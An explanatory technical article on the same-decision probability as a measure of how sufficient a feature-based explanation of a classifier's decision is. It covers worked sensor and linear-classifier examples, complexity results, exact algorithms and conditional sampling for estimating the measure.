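# Estimating how sufficient an explanation is: conditional sampling and lower bounds for the same-decision probability

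## What does it mean for part of an input to be sufficient for a prediction?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to a class, such as a loan application to "approve" or "reject", or a medical scan to "tumour" or "no tumour". Many common classifiers, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output, so researchers have built methods for explaining one decision at a time. Some of these methods return a short list of input features that are said to be sufficient, meaning that the decision stays the same as long as those features keep their present values, whatever happens to the rest of the input. This may be true always or only most of the time, and the same-decision probability (SDP) measures how often it is true.

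Suppose a classifier with two classes, positive and negative, computes a predicted probability f(x) of the positive class from an input x. Its decision C(x) is positive if f(x) is at least a threshold T and negative otherwise. Many classifiers work internally with log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), where log is the natural logarithm, so 0.5 has log-odds 0, 0.9 has 2.20 and 0.99 has 4.60. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns log-odds s back into a probability. Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the decision is the same on either scale as long as T is converted too. For example, a threshold of 0.55 becomes log(0.55/0.45), or 0.201.

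An explanation of the decision on x consists of some of the features, fixed at their values in x. We write z for these fixed features and m for one assignment of values to the remaining, unfixed features. Together, z and m form a full input zm, called a completion of z. The original x is one of these completions.

### Every completion, or nearly every one

A set of fixed features is strictly sufficient if the classifier makes the same decision on every completion. Such a set is usually called a "sufficient reason". *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with four binary features. The classifier outputs 1 when three conditions all hold: x1 or not x3; x2 or not x1; x4 or x3. The input is (1, 1, 0, 1). Fixing x1, x2 and x4 at 1 satisfies all three conditions, so the output is 1 whether x3 is 0 or 1.

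The strict definition is attractive because it requires no assumptions about which completions are likely, but its explanations can be large. A single completion that flips the decision disqualifies an explanation, even if that completion never occurs in practice, and one must then fix more features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report that the literature commonly criticizes this rigidity because explanations can grow too large to be informative.

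A linear classifier from Subercaseaux and colleagues shows how much larger a strict explanation can be than a probabilistic one. It has 1,000 binary features. The first, x1, has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the decision is positive when the weighted sum reaches 1,250. In the input, every feature equals 1. With x1 fixed, a positive decision needs only 250 of the remaining 999 features to be 1, but a strict explanation must guarantee this by fixing 250 of them, for a total of 251 features. Suppose instead that the other features are fair coin flips. About 500 of them will be 1, and fewer than 250 will be 1 with probability below one in a million, so fixing x1 alone is almost always sufficient.

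That example is built to make the point, but the gap also appears on ordinary data. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, trained a decision forest on the "adult" dataset, a standard table of census records, which they cut to 11 features so that a brute-force search could find the smallest strictly sufficient sets. Those sets needed 39% of the features on average. With 18% of the features, about two of them, the decision already stayed the same with probability 0.95 on average. (The standard deviation was 0.08, so some of the two-feature explanations did worse than that.)

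Adding a feature to a strictly sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, but when sufficiency is a probability, a longer explanation can be less sufficient. Another linear classifier in Subercaseaux and colleagues has weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and threshold 5, and it classifies the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) as positive. If we fix the first feature and set the rest by fair coin flips, the decision stays positive with probability 1/2. If we also fix the second feature at its value of 0, the probability drops to 3/8, because that feature has a positive weight and a value of 0 makes a positive decision less likely. Bassan and colleagues prove that this can happen only for explanations of single inputs, since adding a feature never lowers the probability averaged over all inputs.

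### The same-decision probability

To speak of probability at all, one needs a model of the features. Let Pr be such a model, and let Pr(m | z) be the conditioned model, the distribution of the unfixed features once the fixed ones have their values. The SDP of z is the total probability of the completions on which the classifier decides as it did on x:

SDP(z) = Σ Pr(m | z) · [C(zm) = C(x)]

The sum runs over all assignments m, and the square bracket equals 1 when the two decisions agree and 0 when they differ.

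A strictly sufficient explanation has an SDP of 1 under any model. An SDP of 1 implies strict sufficiency only when the model gives every completion a positive probability, because the decision may flip on zero-probability completions without lowering the SDP.

The same quantity goes by several names. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define a "δ-relevant set" as a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the decision with probability at least δ, which means its SDP is at least δ. The full set of features is always 1-relevant and every set is 0-relevant, so the interesting question is how small a set can be for a δ close to 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues call such a set a "δ-sufficient reason". Izza and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, note that other authors call the probability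 itself the set's "precision".

These three works assume that the features are independent and uniformly distributed, so every completion counts equally. This assumption simplifies proofs but is rarely true of data. A δ-sufficient reason under uniform features and an SDP of δ under a learned model use the same formula with different weights, so the resulting probabilities can differ. The definition in Bassan and colleagues allows any distribution, as the SDP does.

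### From noisy sensors to explanations

Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced the SDP in 2010 for decisions based on noisy sensors, before it was used to explain classifiers. Choi, Yexiang Xue and Darwiche formally defined it in 2012. They used Bayesian networks, which are probability models represented as graphs. Each node is a variable with a table of probabilities that depend on its parent nodes. A decision maker observes some variables, computes the probability of a hypothesis, and acts if that probability reaches T. The worry is that more observations might have reversed the decision.

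*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) illustrates this with two sensors that both read positive. Given those readings, the probability of the hypothesis is 0.881, above the threshold of 0.6. But each sensor may be accurate, stuck on positive, or inverted, and the decision maker cannot observe which. In four of the nine possible combinations, the hypothesis would still pass the threshold if the decision maker knew the combination. The SDP is the total probability of those four, 0.975, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the decision is fairly robust. They propose using the SDP to decide when to stop gathering information, and in 2015 they applied it to adaptive tests for students. Another group has used it on mammography reports.

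All this work uses the same distribution to give the probability of the missing observations and to define the classifier, which compares the hypothesis probability with T. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, applied the measure to explaining Bayesian network classifiers, and *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) also treats it as a way to convey confidence in a threshold-based decision. Wang and colleagues then separated the classifier from the distribution, so that C can be any classifier, such as a decision forest, and Pr is a separate model of the features. The formula above expresses this version.

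Their definition also differs from the older one in which decision must be preserved. In the Bayesian network setting, it is the decision made from the observed variables alone. For an explanation, it is the decision on the full input x, which is already known, and the "missing" features are missing only because the explanation leaves them out.

### Four sensors by hand

Chen and colleagues describe an intrusion detector small enough to work through completely. The hypothesis D, that there is an intrusion, has prior probability 0.5. Four sensors, S1 to S4, each read + or − and are independent given D. They report the true state with probability 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 respectively. The threshold is T = 0.55.

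Suppose all four sensors read +. The probability of an intrusion is 0.806, so the decision is positive. The explanation "because S1 and S2 read +" fixes only those two readings, which on their own put the probability of an intrusion at 0.599. S3 and S4 are unfixed, which leaves four completions. The probability of the completion in which both read + is 0.599 × 0.60 × 0.65 (there is an intrusion and both sensors detect it) plus 0.401 × 0.40 × 0.35 (there is none and both are wrong), or 0.290. The classifier's score on this completion is the intrusion term's share of that total, 0.806. The same calculation gives the other rows.

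| S3 | S4 | Probability of the completion | Predicted probability of intrusion | Log-odds | Decision at T = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.290 | 0.806 | 1.426 | positive |
| + | − | 0.230 | 0.547 | 0.188 | negative |
| − | + | 0.240 | 0.649 | 0.615 | positive |
| − | − | 0.240 | 0.349 | −0.623 | negative |

Two completions keep the positive decision, so the SDP is 0.290 + 0.240 = 0.530. The readings of S1 and S2 are a poor explanation because, given only those readings, the classifier's decision on the full input is close to a coin toss. Uniform weights on the four completions would have given an SDP of exactly 0.5.

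The explanation "because S3 and S4 read +" is strictly sufficient. Each reading adds or subtracts a fixed amount in log-odds: 0.201 for S1 and for S2, 0.405 for S3 and 0.619 for S4. The positive readings of S3 and S4 contribute 1.025. In the worst case S1 and S2 both read −, and the total falls to 0.623, well above the threshold of 0.201. No completion flips the decision, so the SDP is 1. Both explanations name two positive readings of the same input, and S3 and S4 are only slightly better sensors than S1 and S2.

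The SDP also depends on the decision being explained. If S4 had read − in the original input, the score would have been 0.547 and the decision negative. The readings of S1 and S2 would be the same, leaving the same four completions, but the SDP would be the probability of the completions that give a negative decision, which is 0.470.

Listing the completions is easy with two unfixed sensors. Each further binary feature doubles their number, and exact computation is hard in general.

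### What happens when the threshold moves

In the table, the completion with S3 = + and S4 = − misses the threshold by 0.003, so it adds nothing to the SDP, just like the completion that scores 0.349. Lowering T from 0.55 to 0.54 puts the closer completion above the threshold, and its whole probability of 0.230 then counts. The SDP of the first explanation rises from 0.530 to 0.760, although the classifier's scores and the model of the features stay the same.

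Between jumps the SDP is flat. For the input in which all sensors read +, and the explanation that fixes S1 and S2, the full picture is:

| Threshold T | Completions that reach T | SDP |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.349 | 4 | 1 |
| above 0.349, up to 0.547 | 3 | 0.760 |
| above 0.547, up to 0.649 | 2 | 0.530 |
| above 0.649, up to 0.806 | 1 | 0.290 |

When the threshold T is above 0.806, the decision is negative on the original input and on every other completion, so the SDP returns to 1. With thousands of completions, the SDP usually changes in smaller steps, but it can still change a lot when many completions score close to T. Renooij describes properties of the SDP that make it possible to study how robust it is to such changes in the threshold. Thresholds are often a matter of policy, and an explanation certified as sufficient at one threshold may not be sufficient at another.

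Changing the threshold can change which features are selected as well as how many. In *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks*, Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2017) choose which features to observe before their values are known, so they average the SDP over the possible values to get the expected SDP. On "alarm", a benchmark network with 37 nodes, their algorithm selected three features for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. From 0.7 upwards, a single feature was enough for an expected SDP of 1. Information gain, the standard selection criterion, does not depend on the threshold, so it gives the same features throughout.

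*On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Choi and Van den Broeck, 2018) gives an even starker example. A student passes a three-question quiz if the probability that they have mastered the subject is at least 0.07, and about 32% of students pass. If the instructor keeps only the third question and the same threshold, everyone passes, so the short quiz agrees with the full one only for that 32%. Raising the short quiz's threshold to 0.15 increases the agreement to 75%.

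### Averaging the score instead of the decision

The jumps come from reducing each score to a yes or no before averaging. One can also average the scores themselves. The expected prediction is the mean of the predicted probability over the completions, and the expected log-odds are the mean of the log-odds:

Expected prediction = Σ Pr(m | z) · f(zm)

Expected log-odds = Σ Pr(m | z) · log( f(zm) / (1 − f(zm)) )

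For S1 = S2 = +, the four rows of the table give an expected prediction of 0.599 and expected log-odds of 0.454. The expected prediction equals the prediction from the two readings alone because the classifier and the feature model are the same distribution, so averaging over what the other sensors might read returns the current belief. This shortcut isn't available with a separate classifier. Neither average depends on the threshold T, so both stay the same when T moves from 0.55 to 0.54.

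Applying the sigmoid to the average log-odds does not give the average probability. The sigmoid of 0.454 is 0.612, slightly above 0.599. Averaging log-odds also gives more weight to extreme scores. Raising one completion's score from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to its predicted probability but 2.3 to its log-odds.

Both averages reflect the classifier's confidence, but the SDP does not. Wang and colleagues point out that the SDP does not distinguish a classifier that scores just above the threshold from one that scores 0.99, and that a doctor would want to know the difference, because the probability that a patient has cancer matters more than a yes or no. For example, at T = 0.55, an explanation has an SDP of 1 whether its completions all score 0.551 or all score 0.99.

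The averages also omit how the scores are distributed around the threshold. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of the sensor network, both with S3 and S4 reading + and a threshold of 0.5. The belief in an intrusion, which is also the expected prediction, is 0.775 in the first version and 0.599 in the second. The first decision has the larger margin but an SDP of only 0.781, while the second has an SDP of 1, because the two remaining sensors are strong enough to overturn only the first decision.

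The same tension arises when choosing what to observe. Choi and colleagues imagine a programme chair who accepts a paper if the probability that it is high quality is at least 0.6. The chair would ideally consult two reviewers but has time to read only one document, either a reviewer's report or the area chair's summary of both. The second reviewer's report is the most informative about quality, leaving 0.57 bits of uncertainty compared with 0.60 for the summary. Yet decisions based on the summary match the two-reviewer decisions on 92% of papers, compared with 90% for either reviewer's report. If the aim is to reproduce a decision, the SDP is the right measure and the averages are proxies.

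They are still useful stand-ins because exact algorithms can compute the expected prediction efficiently for several pairs of classifier and feature model, including decision trees with a suitable feature model. Wang and colleagues therefore search for the explanation with the highest expected prediction, and prove that an average of this kind also yields a lower bound on the SDP.

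## Why is the exact probability hard to compute?

Working with the SDP involves evaluation, which means computing the SDP of a given explanation, and search, which means finding a small set of features whose SDP is at least some target δ. Both are hard in general, but one can be easier than the other for particular classifiers. Evaluation is easy on a decision tree with uniformly distributed features, while search remains hard. On a linear classifier, exact evaluation is hard, but an algorithm can quickly find a smallest explanation if a small error in δ is acceptable.

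### Counting completions

The obvious way to evaluate an explanation is to list all the completions, as in the four-row sensor example. Chen and colleagues timed this on real Bayesian networks. With 20 unfixed variables and 1.6 million completions, it took 643 seconds. With 24 variables and 16.8 million completions, it did not finish within their 20-minute limit. A hundred unfixed binary features would give about 10^30 completions.

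There are good reasons to doubt that any algorithm can compute the total efficiently for all classifiers, even if it avoids listing every completion. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Suppose that the features are binary and uniform and that the classifier is a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so they are at least as hard to handle. All completions then have equal weight, and the SDP is the fraction of completions that keep the decision. Evaluating an explanation therefore amounts to counting the assignments that make a Boolean formula true.

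Even deciding whether one such assignment exists is hard. This problem, called SAT, belongs to NP, the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the proof is the assignment itself. SAT is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. The class #P contains the corresponding problems of counting the proofs.

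Checking strict sufficiency only requires determining whether any completion flips the decision. For δ below 1, Wäldchen and colleagues show that checking whether a given set reaches δ is a problem in PP, the class of yes/no questions that ask whether more than half of all candidates pass a polynomial-time test. Their proof converts "at least δ" into "more than half". For δ = 0.9, it uses an AND gate to join the circuit to an independent random event of probability slightly above 0.55, which brings 0.9 down to just over 0.5. The check is also PP-hard, and being able to answer such questions is enough to compute the SDP exactly. Asking whether the SDP is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, gives the exact count of completions that keep the decision after about as many questions as there are unfixed features.

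Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a proof that computing the exact SDP is #P-hard even for linear classifiers with uniform binary features. The linear example with 1,000 features was easy only because 999 of the weights were equal, so for those features only the number of 1s mattered. With arbitrary weights, the features can't be grouped this way, and one has to count the combinations of feature values whose weighted sum reaches the threshold.

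### When every completion needs its own inference

In the original Bayesian-network setting, computing the probability of the hypothesis for a single completion can also require a sum over all the network variables that remain unobserved. The SDP is then a sum over completions in which each term contains another large sum. Arthur Choi, Xue and Darwiche proved in 2012 that deciding whether this SDP exceeds a given number is complete for PP^PP, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. PP^PP contains the majority questions in which testing each candidate may require answering another majority question.

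*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) matches four standard queries on Bayesian networks with four questions about Boolean formulas. Each class in the table contains the one above it.

| Class | Typical question about a Boolean formula | Question about a Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Does some assignment make it true? | Does some assignment to all variables have probability above k? |
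| PP | Do most assignments make it true? | Does one value of one variable have probability above k? |
| NP^PP | Can one set the first group of variables so that most settings of the rest make it true? | Does some assignment to a chosen group of variables have probability above k? |
| PP^PP | For most settings of the first group, do most settings of the rest make it true? | Is the SDP above k? |

The proof that the SDP belongs to PP^PP, which Chen and colleagues simplify, is a randomized procedure for deciding whether the SDP exceeds k. Draw a full assignment at random from the network. If it disagrees with the fixed features, answer "yes" or "no" by a fair coin flip. If it agrees with them, compute the probability of the hypothesis, with the help of a subroutine for PP problems, and see whether the decision stays the same. If it does, answer "yes" with probability 1 − k/2, and otherwise with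 probability (1 − k)/2. The overall chance of "yes" works out to

1/2 + (SDP − k) · Pr(z)/2

which is above one half exactly when the SDP is above k. As a practical method this is hopeless. Pr(z) shrinks as the explanation grows, and the SDP may differ from k only in a distant decimal place, so the chance of "yes" can be so close to one half that no feasible number of repetitions would reveal which side it is on.

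### Naive Bayes and the splitting of numbers

A naive Bayes classifier is a Bayesian network in which the features are independent once the class is known, like the four sensors of the intrusion detector. Each feature adds its own amount to the log-odds, so the inner sum disappears. Computing the SDP is still NP-hard. Chen and colleagues prove this by a reduction, showing how an algorithm for the SDP would solve the number-partitioning problem, which is known to be hard. That problem asks whether one can split a list of positive integers into two groups with equal sums.

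The list 1, 2, 3 can be encoded as a naive Bayes classifier with one binary feature per number and a prior of 1/2 for the positive class. The feature for the number c should add c to the log-odds (base 2) when it is true and subtract c when it is false. This happens if the feature is true with probability 2^c/(2^c + 1) in the positive class and 1/(2^c + 1) in the negative class. For the three numbers, the probabilities in the positive class are 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. A completion gives each number a plus or minus sign, and its log-odds are the sum of the signed numbers. A balanced split of the list is therefore a completion whose log-odds are 0.

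Suppose the threshold is 2/3, which is 1 in base-2 log-odds, and every feature of the input is true. The input's log-odds are 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the decision is positive. The empty explanation fixes no features, so its SDP is the probability that the signed sum is at least 1.

Flipping all the features of a completion reverses the sign of its sum and leaves its probability unchanged. Positive and negative sums are therefore equally likely overall, and since the sums are whole numbers, every positive one reaches the threshold. This gives

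SDP = (1 − probability that the sum is 0)/2

The SDP is exactly 1/2 if the list has no balanced split, and lower if it has one. For the list 1, 2, 3, two completions have sum 0 (1 + 2 − 3 and −1 − 2 + 3), each with probability 8/135, so the SDP is 119/270, or about 0.441. For 1, 2, 4, no choice of signs gives a sum of 0, so the SDP is 1/2.

Computing the SDP exactly is therefore enough to tell whether the list splits. But with a long list of large numbers, the balanced completions may be so improbable that the SDP is 0.4999999 in one case and 0.5 in the other. All the difficulty lies in distinguishing these two values, and the difference is too small to matter when choosing an explanation.

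### What exact algorithms can handle

These are worst-case results, and many actual problems are easier. Chen and colleagues give an exact algorithm that sets the unfixed features one at a time and stops exploring a branch once the remaining features cannot change whether the decision holds. It starts with the features that can shift the log-odds most, because setting them leaves the least uncertainty about the decision. One of their examples has three unfixed features, a current log-odds of 0 and a threshold of 0. The first feature adds 3.0 if positive and subtracts 2.17 if negative, and the other two each add or subtract 1.22. If the first is positive, the others can lower the total only to 0.56, so all four completions keep the decision and the algorithm adds their joint probability in one step. If the first two are both negative, the total is −3.39 and the last feature cannot raise it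 to 0, so the algorithm discards that branch. It visits 7 of the 15 points in the search tree.

For general Bayesian networks, the algorithm groups unfixed variables that depend on each other and treats each group as one feature with many values. On a chess dataset with 30 unfixed features and 1.6 billion completions, it took 15.5 seconds. Chen and colleagues also generated random networks of 100 variables with 25 unfixed. Brute force solved none of these within two hours, while the new algorithm solved more than 70%. The algorithm is fastest when the threshold is far from the current probability of the hypothesis and the unfixed variables fall into many independent groups. In the worst case, its running time is still exponential in the number of unfixed variables.

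Choi and colleagues instead start by translating the network into a circuit. They order the variables so that the features to be observed are outermost, the remaining features come next, and all other variables are innermost. Once every feature has a value, the inner part of the circuit gives the joint probability of those values and the hypothesis, and the probability of the values alone. The score is the first divided by the second. The algorithm compares the score with the threshold to decide whether to keep or drop the corresponding probability, then sums the kept probabilities on the way back up the circuit. This takes time linear in the size of the circuit, and it gives the expected SDP for general Bayesian networks, which no earlier algorithm could do. The translation is now the hard step, because the circuit can be exponentially larger than the network, and a poor ordering of the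 variables can increase its size exponentially.

For a decision tree with uniform features, the SDP can be computed exactly in time proportional to the size of the tree. Every completion ends in exactly one leaf. If the path to a leaf contradicts a fixed feature, no completion reaches that leaf. Otherwise, a random completion reaches it with probability 1/2^k, where k is the number of unfixed features tested along the path. The SDP is the sum of these probabilities over the leaves with the right label. If the features are independent but not uniform, the same sum works with each feature's own probabilities in place of 1/2.

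### Choosing which features to fix

A second source of difficulty is the number of possible explanations, which is 2^d for an input with d features. Wäldchen and colleagues consider the problem of deciding whether an input has an explanation of at most k features with an SDP of at least δ. They prove that, for Boolean circuits with uniform features and any δ in [1/2, 1), this problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems of deciding whether some candidate passes a PP test. The NP part comes from choosing the set of features, and the PP part from checking whether that set reaches δ.

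To prove that the problem is this hard, Wäldchen and colleagues start from the typical NP^PP question in the table, where one may set a group of variables freely to 0 or 1. An explanation can only keep features at the values they already have, so they give the classifier two copies of each variable, one with value 0 in the input and one with value 1. Fixing the first copy corresponds to choosing 0, and fixing the second corresponds to choosing 1. When the two copies disagree in a completion, a coin flip decides the output. These completions therefore split evenly between the two outputs, and only completions where the copies agree can affect the majority.

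Finding a smallest explanation can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows that for every fixed δ with 0 < δ ≤ 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a smallest explanation for a decision tree unless P = NP.

A more modest goal is to find a subset-minimal explanation, which contains no smaller explanation that also reaches δ. This is easy for strict sufficiency, where one can start with all the features and keep dropping one as long as the rest remain sufficient. When no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be dropped either, because adding features to a strictly sufficient set always leaves it sufficient.

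This argument fails when δ is below 1. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three binary features in which the decision is positive unless exactly two of the features are 1. The input is (1, 1, 1), which is positive, and δ is 5/8. Fixing all three features gives an SDP of 1. Dropping any one of them leaves two completions, one positive and one negative, so the SDP falls to 1/2 and the procedure stops with all three features. But the empty explanation is also sufficient, because five of the eight possible inputs are positive and its SDP is therefore 5/8. The procedure misses it because it drops one feature at a time, and all the sets in between have an SDP below δ.

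Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal explanations for decision trees when δ is part of the input, again unless P = NP. They leave open whether this still holds when δ is fixed in advance. One exception is monotone trees, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive decision negative. For these, dropping features one by one works again. If each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, one can even find a smallest explanation by solving the subtrees separately and combining the results. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues encode the search as a SAT problem and use a SAT solver, a program that often works well on practical cases of such problems. They tested this on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits.

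### What a tolerance buys

Wäldchen and colleagues observe that the choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary, so there is little point in distinguishing an SDP of exactly δ from one just below it. They therefore introduce a gap γ. The algorithm must accept a set whose SDP is at least δ and reject one whose SDP is below δ − γ, but it may give either answer for a set in between.

With the gap, an algorithm can do the check by drawing random completions and accepting if the decision stays the same on at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them. The number of draws depends on γ and on the acceptable risk of error, but not on the number of features. This moves the check from PP to BPP, the class of yes/no questions that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating such an algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as one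 likes. This doesn't work for PP questions, because the majority may be too slim for repetition to detect. The number-partitioning construction is hard only because it requires telling apart probabilities such as 0.4999999 and 0.5, which differ by less than any reasonable γ.

The argument depends on completions being easy to draw. Coin flips are enough when the features are uniform, but a realistic model may be hard to sample from once it is conditioned.

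The gap helps much less with search. A trivial algorithm returns all d features, which is at most d times too many. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, even with the gap, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor, such as d^0.9 or d^0.99, unless P = NP.

The construction starts from an arbitrary Boolean formula. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if a long row of extra features are all 1. In the input being explained, every feature is 1. Each variable of the formula is the AND of several input features, so it is almost always 0 unless the explanation fixes those features. If some assignment makes the formula true, a small explanation exists. It fixes the features behind the variables that the assignment sets to 1, and the other variables will almost certainly be 0, as the assignment requires. If no assignment makes the formula true, only the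 extra features can produce a 1, so an explanation has to fix nearly all of them. Because the row can be very long, even a crude approximation of the smallest explanation's size would be enough to distinguish the two cases and so solve SAT.

A 2023 result by Alexander Kozachinskiy, restated by Subercaseaux and colleagues, also rules out good approximations for decision trees, even with a tolerance on δ, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

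Subercaseaux and colleagues describe linear classifiers as the first class of models with a positive result of this kind. Their algorithm returns the smallest possible explanation for some target δ* within ε of the requested δ. They argue that a bank customer who asks for a 95% explanation would not mind getting 94.9997%, but would mind a much longer list of features. The list can get much longer, because they also prove that a slight increase in δ can multiply the size of the smallest explanation by nearly the square root of the number of features.

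Two properties of linear classifiers with uniform binary features make this possible. The first is that, for any size k, the k features with the highest scores form the best explanation of that size, so there is one candidate per size instead of an enormous number. A feature's score is the absolute value of its weight, with a plus sign if its present value supports the decision and a minus sign if it works against it. In the earlier five-feature example, with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Adding the third feature to the first raises the SDP from 1/2 to 7/8, and adding the fourth raises it to 1. The best other pair reaches only 5/8.

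The SDP of these candidates also never falls as k grows, so the algorithm can find the right size by binary search, using sampling to estimate the SDP of about log d candidates. If a candidate's SDP is very close to the target, the estimate could fall on the wrong side. The algorithm makes this unlikely by picking the target δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.

The running time is polynomial but can still be long. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a problem with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure as already computationally demanding, and their formula requires more than a hundred million draws per candidate. The result also covers only binary features that all have the same probability of being 1. If the probabilities differ, the highest scores no longer identify the best set, and it is not known whether an efficient algorithm exists. Subercaseaux and colleagues do prove,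 however, that for linear classifiers with independent features, a set from which no single feature can be dropped is always subset-minimal, so the problem in the three-feature example cannot occur.

### Sufficiency averaged over all inputs

Some of the difficulty comes from explaining one input at a time. Bassan and colleagues compare this local task with a global one, in which the same set of features must keep the decision with probability at least δ on average over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so dropping features one at a time does lead to a subset-minimal set. They show that finding such a set takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any polynomial-time classifier if the feature model is a finite table of data.

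With a table of data, evaluation takes only one pass through the rows, so any remaining hardness must come from the search. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal local explanation is still NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Approximating the smallest local explanation within any bounded factor is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP, even if the table has a single row. However, if the features are independent and the table is fixed, adding the most helpful feature at each step gives a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

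A global set identifies the features the classifier generally relies on, so it cannot replace an explanation of why one particular loan was refused. Global sets are also largely untested. Yang (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, notes that the earlier work on global sufficiency is purely theoretical and sets out a plan for testing it. Bassan and colleagues leave open how to guarantee minimality when the probabilities are only estimates.

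### Averages of scores

The expected prediction can also be hard to compute. Pasha Khosravi and colleagues proved in 2019 that computing it is NP-hard even for logistic regression with a naive Bayes model of the features. Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers, with log-odds equal to a constant b plus a weighted sum of the features. But the sigmoid acts on the whole sum, so the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the values of all the others, and one cannot average the features separately.

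The expected log-odds leave the sigmoid out, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

Expected log-odds = b + Σ wᵢ · (average of xᵢ given z)

This is true even if the features depend on each other. The feature model has to provide only the average of each unfixed feature given the fixed ones, which naive Bayes does directly.

In the intrusion detector with S1 and S2 fixed at +, those two sensors contribute 0.401 to the natural log-odds. S3 adds 0.405 when it reads + (probability 0.520) and subtracts 0.405 when it reads − (probability 0.480), so it contributes 0.016 on average. S4 adds 0.619 with probability 0.530 and subtracts 0.619 otherwise, for an average of 0.037. The total is 0.454, which matches the average over the four completions. With thirty unfixed sensors, this method would need thirty terms instead of a billion completions. The same shortcut works for ensembles of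 decision trees that add up log-odds tree by tree, with one average per tree.

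## How are the unfixed features sampled from a conditioned model?

When the exact SDP is out of reach, one can estimate it by drawing completions at random and counting how many keep the decision. For an explanation z of the decision on an input x, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Fix the features in z, which turns the feature model Pr into the conditioned model Pr(m | z).
2. Draw n assignments m₁, …, mₙ from the conditioned model, independently of each other.
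3. Run the classifier on each of the n completions.
4. Report the share of completions on which the decision is the same as on x.

This is called a Monte Carlo estimate. Each draw keeps the decision with probability SDP(z), so the reported share equals the SDP on average, and its error shrinks as n grows. The algorithm uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for neural networks as well as decision trees. For images of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 draws per explanation in about one second. For the intrusion detector with S1 and S2 fixed at +, about 5,300 of 10,000 draws would keep the positive decision.

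Conditioning is the hard part, even for models that are easy to sample from as a whole. In a Bayesian network, one can draw each variable after its parents, so for the intrusion detector one would first draw whether there is an intrusion and then the four readings. But if S1 and S2 must both read +, one has to draw an intrusion with probability 0.599 instead of 0.5. Computing that probability requires Bayes' rule, which can take a lot of computation in a large network.

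Most neural generative models have the same problem. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) reviews the main families. Variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and normalizing flows use a neural network to turn random noise into a data point. Drawing a new image from them is easy, but drawing one that contains 30 given pixels would require finding the noise values that produce those pixels, and no efficient general method exists for that.

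If the unfixed features were drawn without conditioning on the fixed ones, the intrusion detector's SDP would be 0.5 instead of 0.530. This error is small because S1 and S2 are weak sensors. In an image, however, the pixels of some other random digit would surround a few fixed pixels of a 3, and the classifier would be run on images unlike any in the data.

### Drawing and discarding

Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by drawing full inputs from the unconditioned model and keeping only those that agree with z. The kept draws are independent and follow Pr(m | z) exactly. But a draw agrees with z only with probability Pr(z), so each kept draw takes 1/Pr(z) attempts on average. In the intrusion detector, S1 and S2 both read + with probability 0.2525, so about one draw in four is kept.

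Pr(z) usually falls quickly as an explanation gets longer. Wang and colleagues report the average of log Pr(z) over 50 digit images, for explanations with different limits on the number of pixels. If these are natural logarithms, rejection sampling would cost roughly the following:

| Pixel limit | Average log Pr(z) | Attempts per kept draw | Attempts for 10,000 kept draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.98 | 1,075 | 11 million |
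| 20 | −9.90 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 30 | −11.77 | 130,000 | 1.3 billion |

Some images need many more attempts than this. The standard deviation in the last row is 2.88, and an explanation whose log-probability is one standard deviation below average would need 23 billion attempts. For the two-feature explanations of census records, the average log-probability is −3.88, a probability of about one in 48, so rejection sampling is practical. It cannot work if a fixed feature is continuous, because the probability of drawing exactly the right value is zero.

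### What a probabilistic circuit is

Wang and colleagues sample quickly by using a probabilistic circuit as the feature model. A circuit is a network of simple calculations that computes the probability of an input. It has three kinds of node. A leaf holds a distribution over one feature, such as "+ with probability 0.55", or over several. A product node multiplies the values of its children, which treats them as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children's values, with weights that add up to 1, so it represents a mixture of their distributions.

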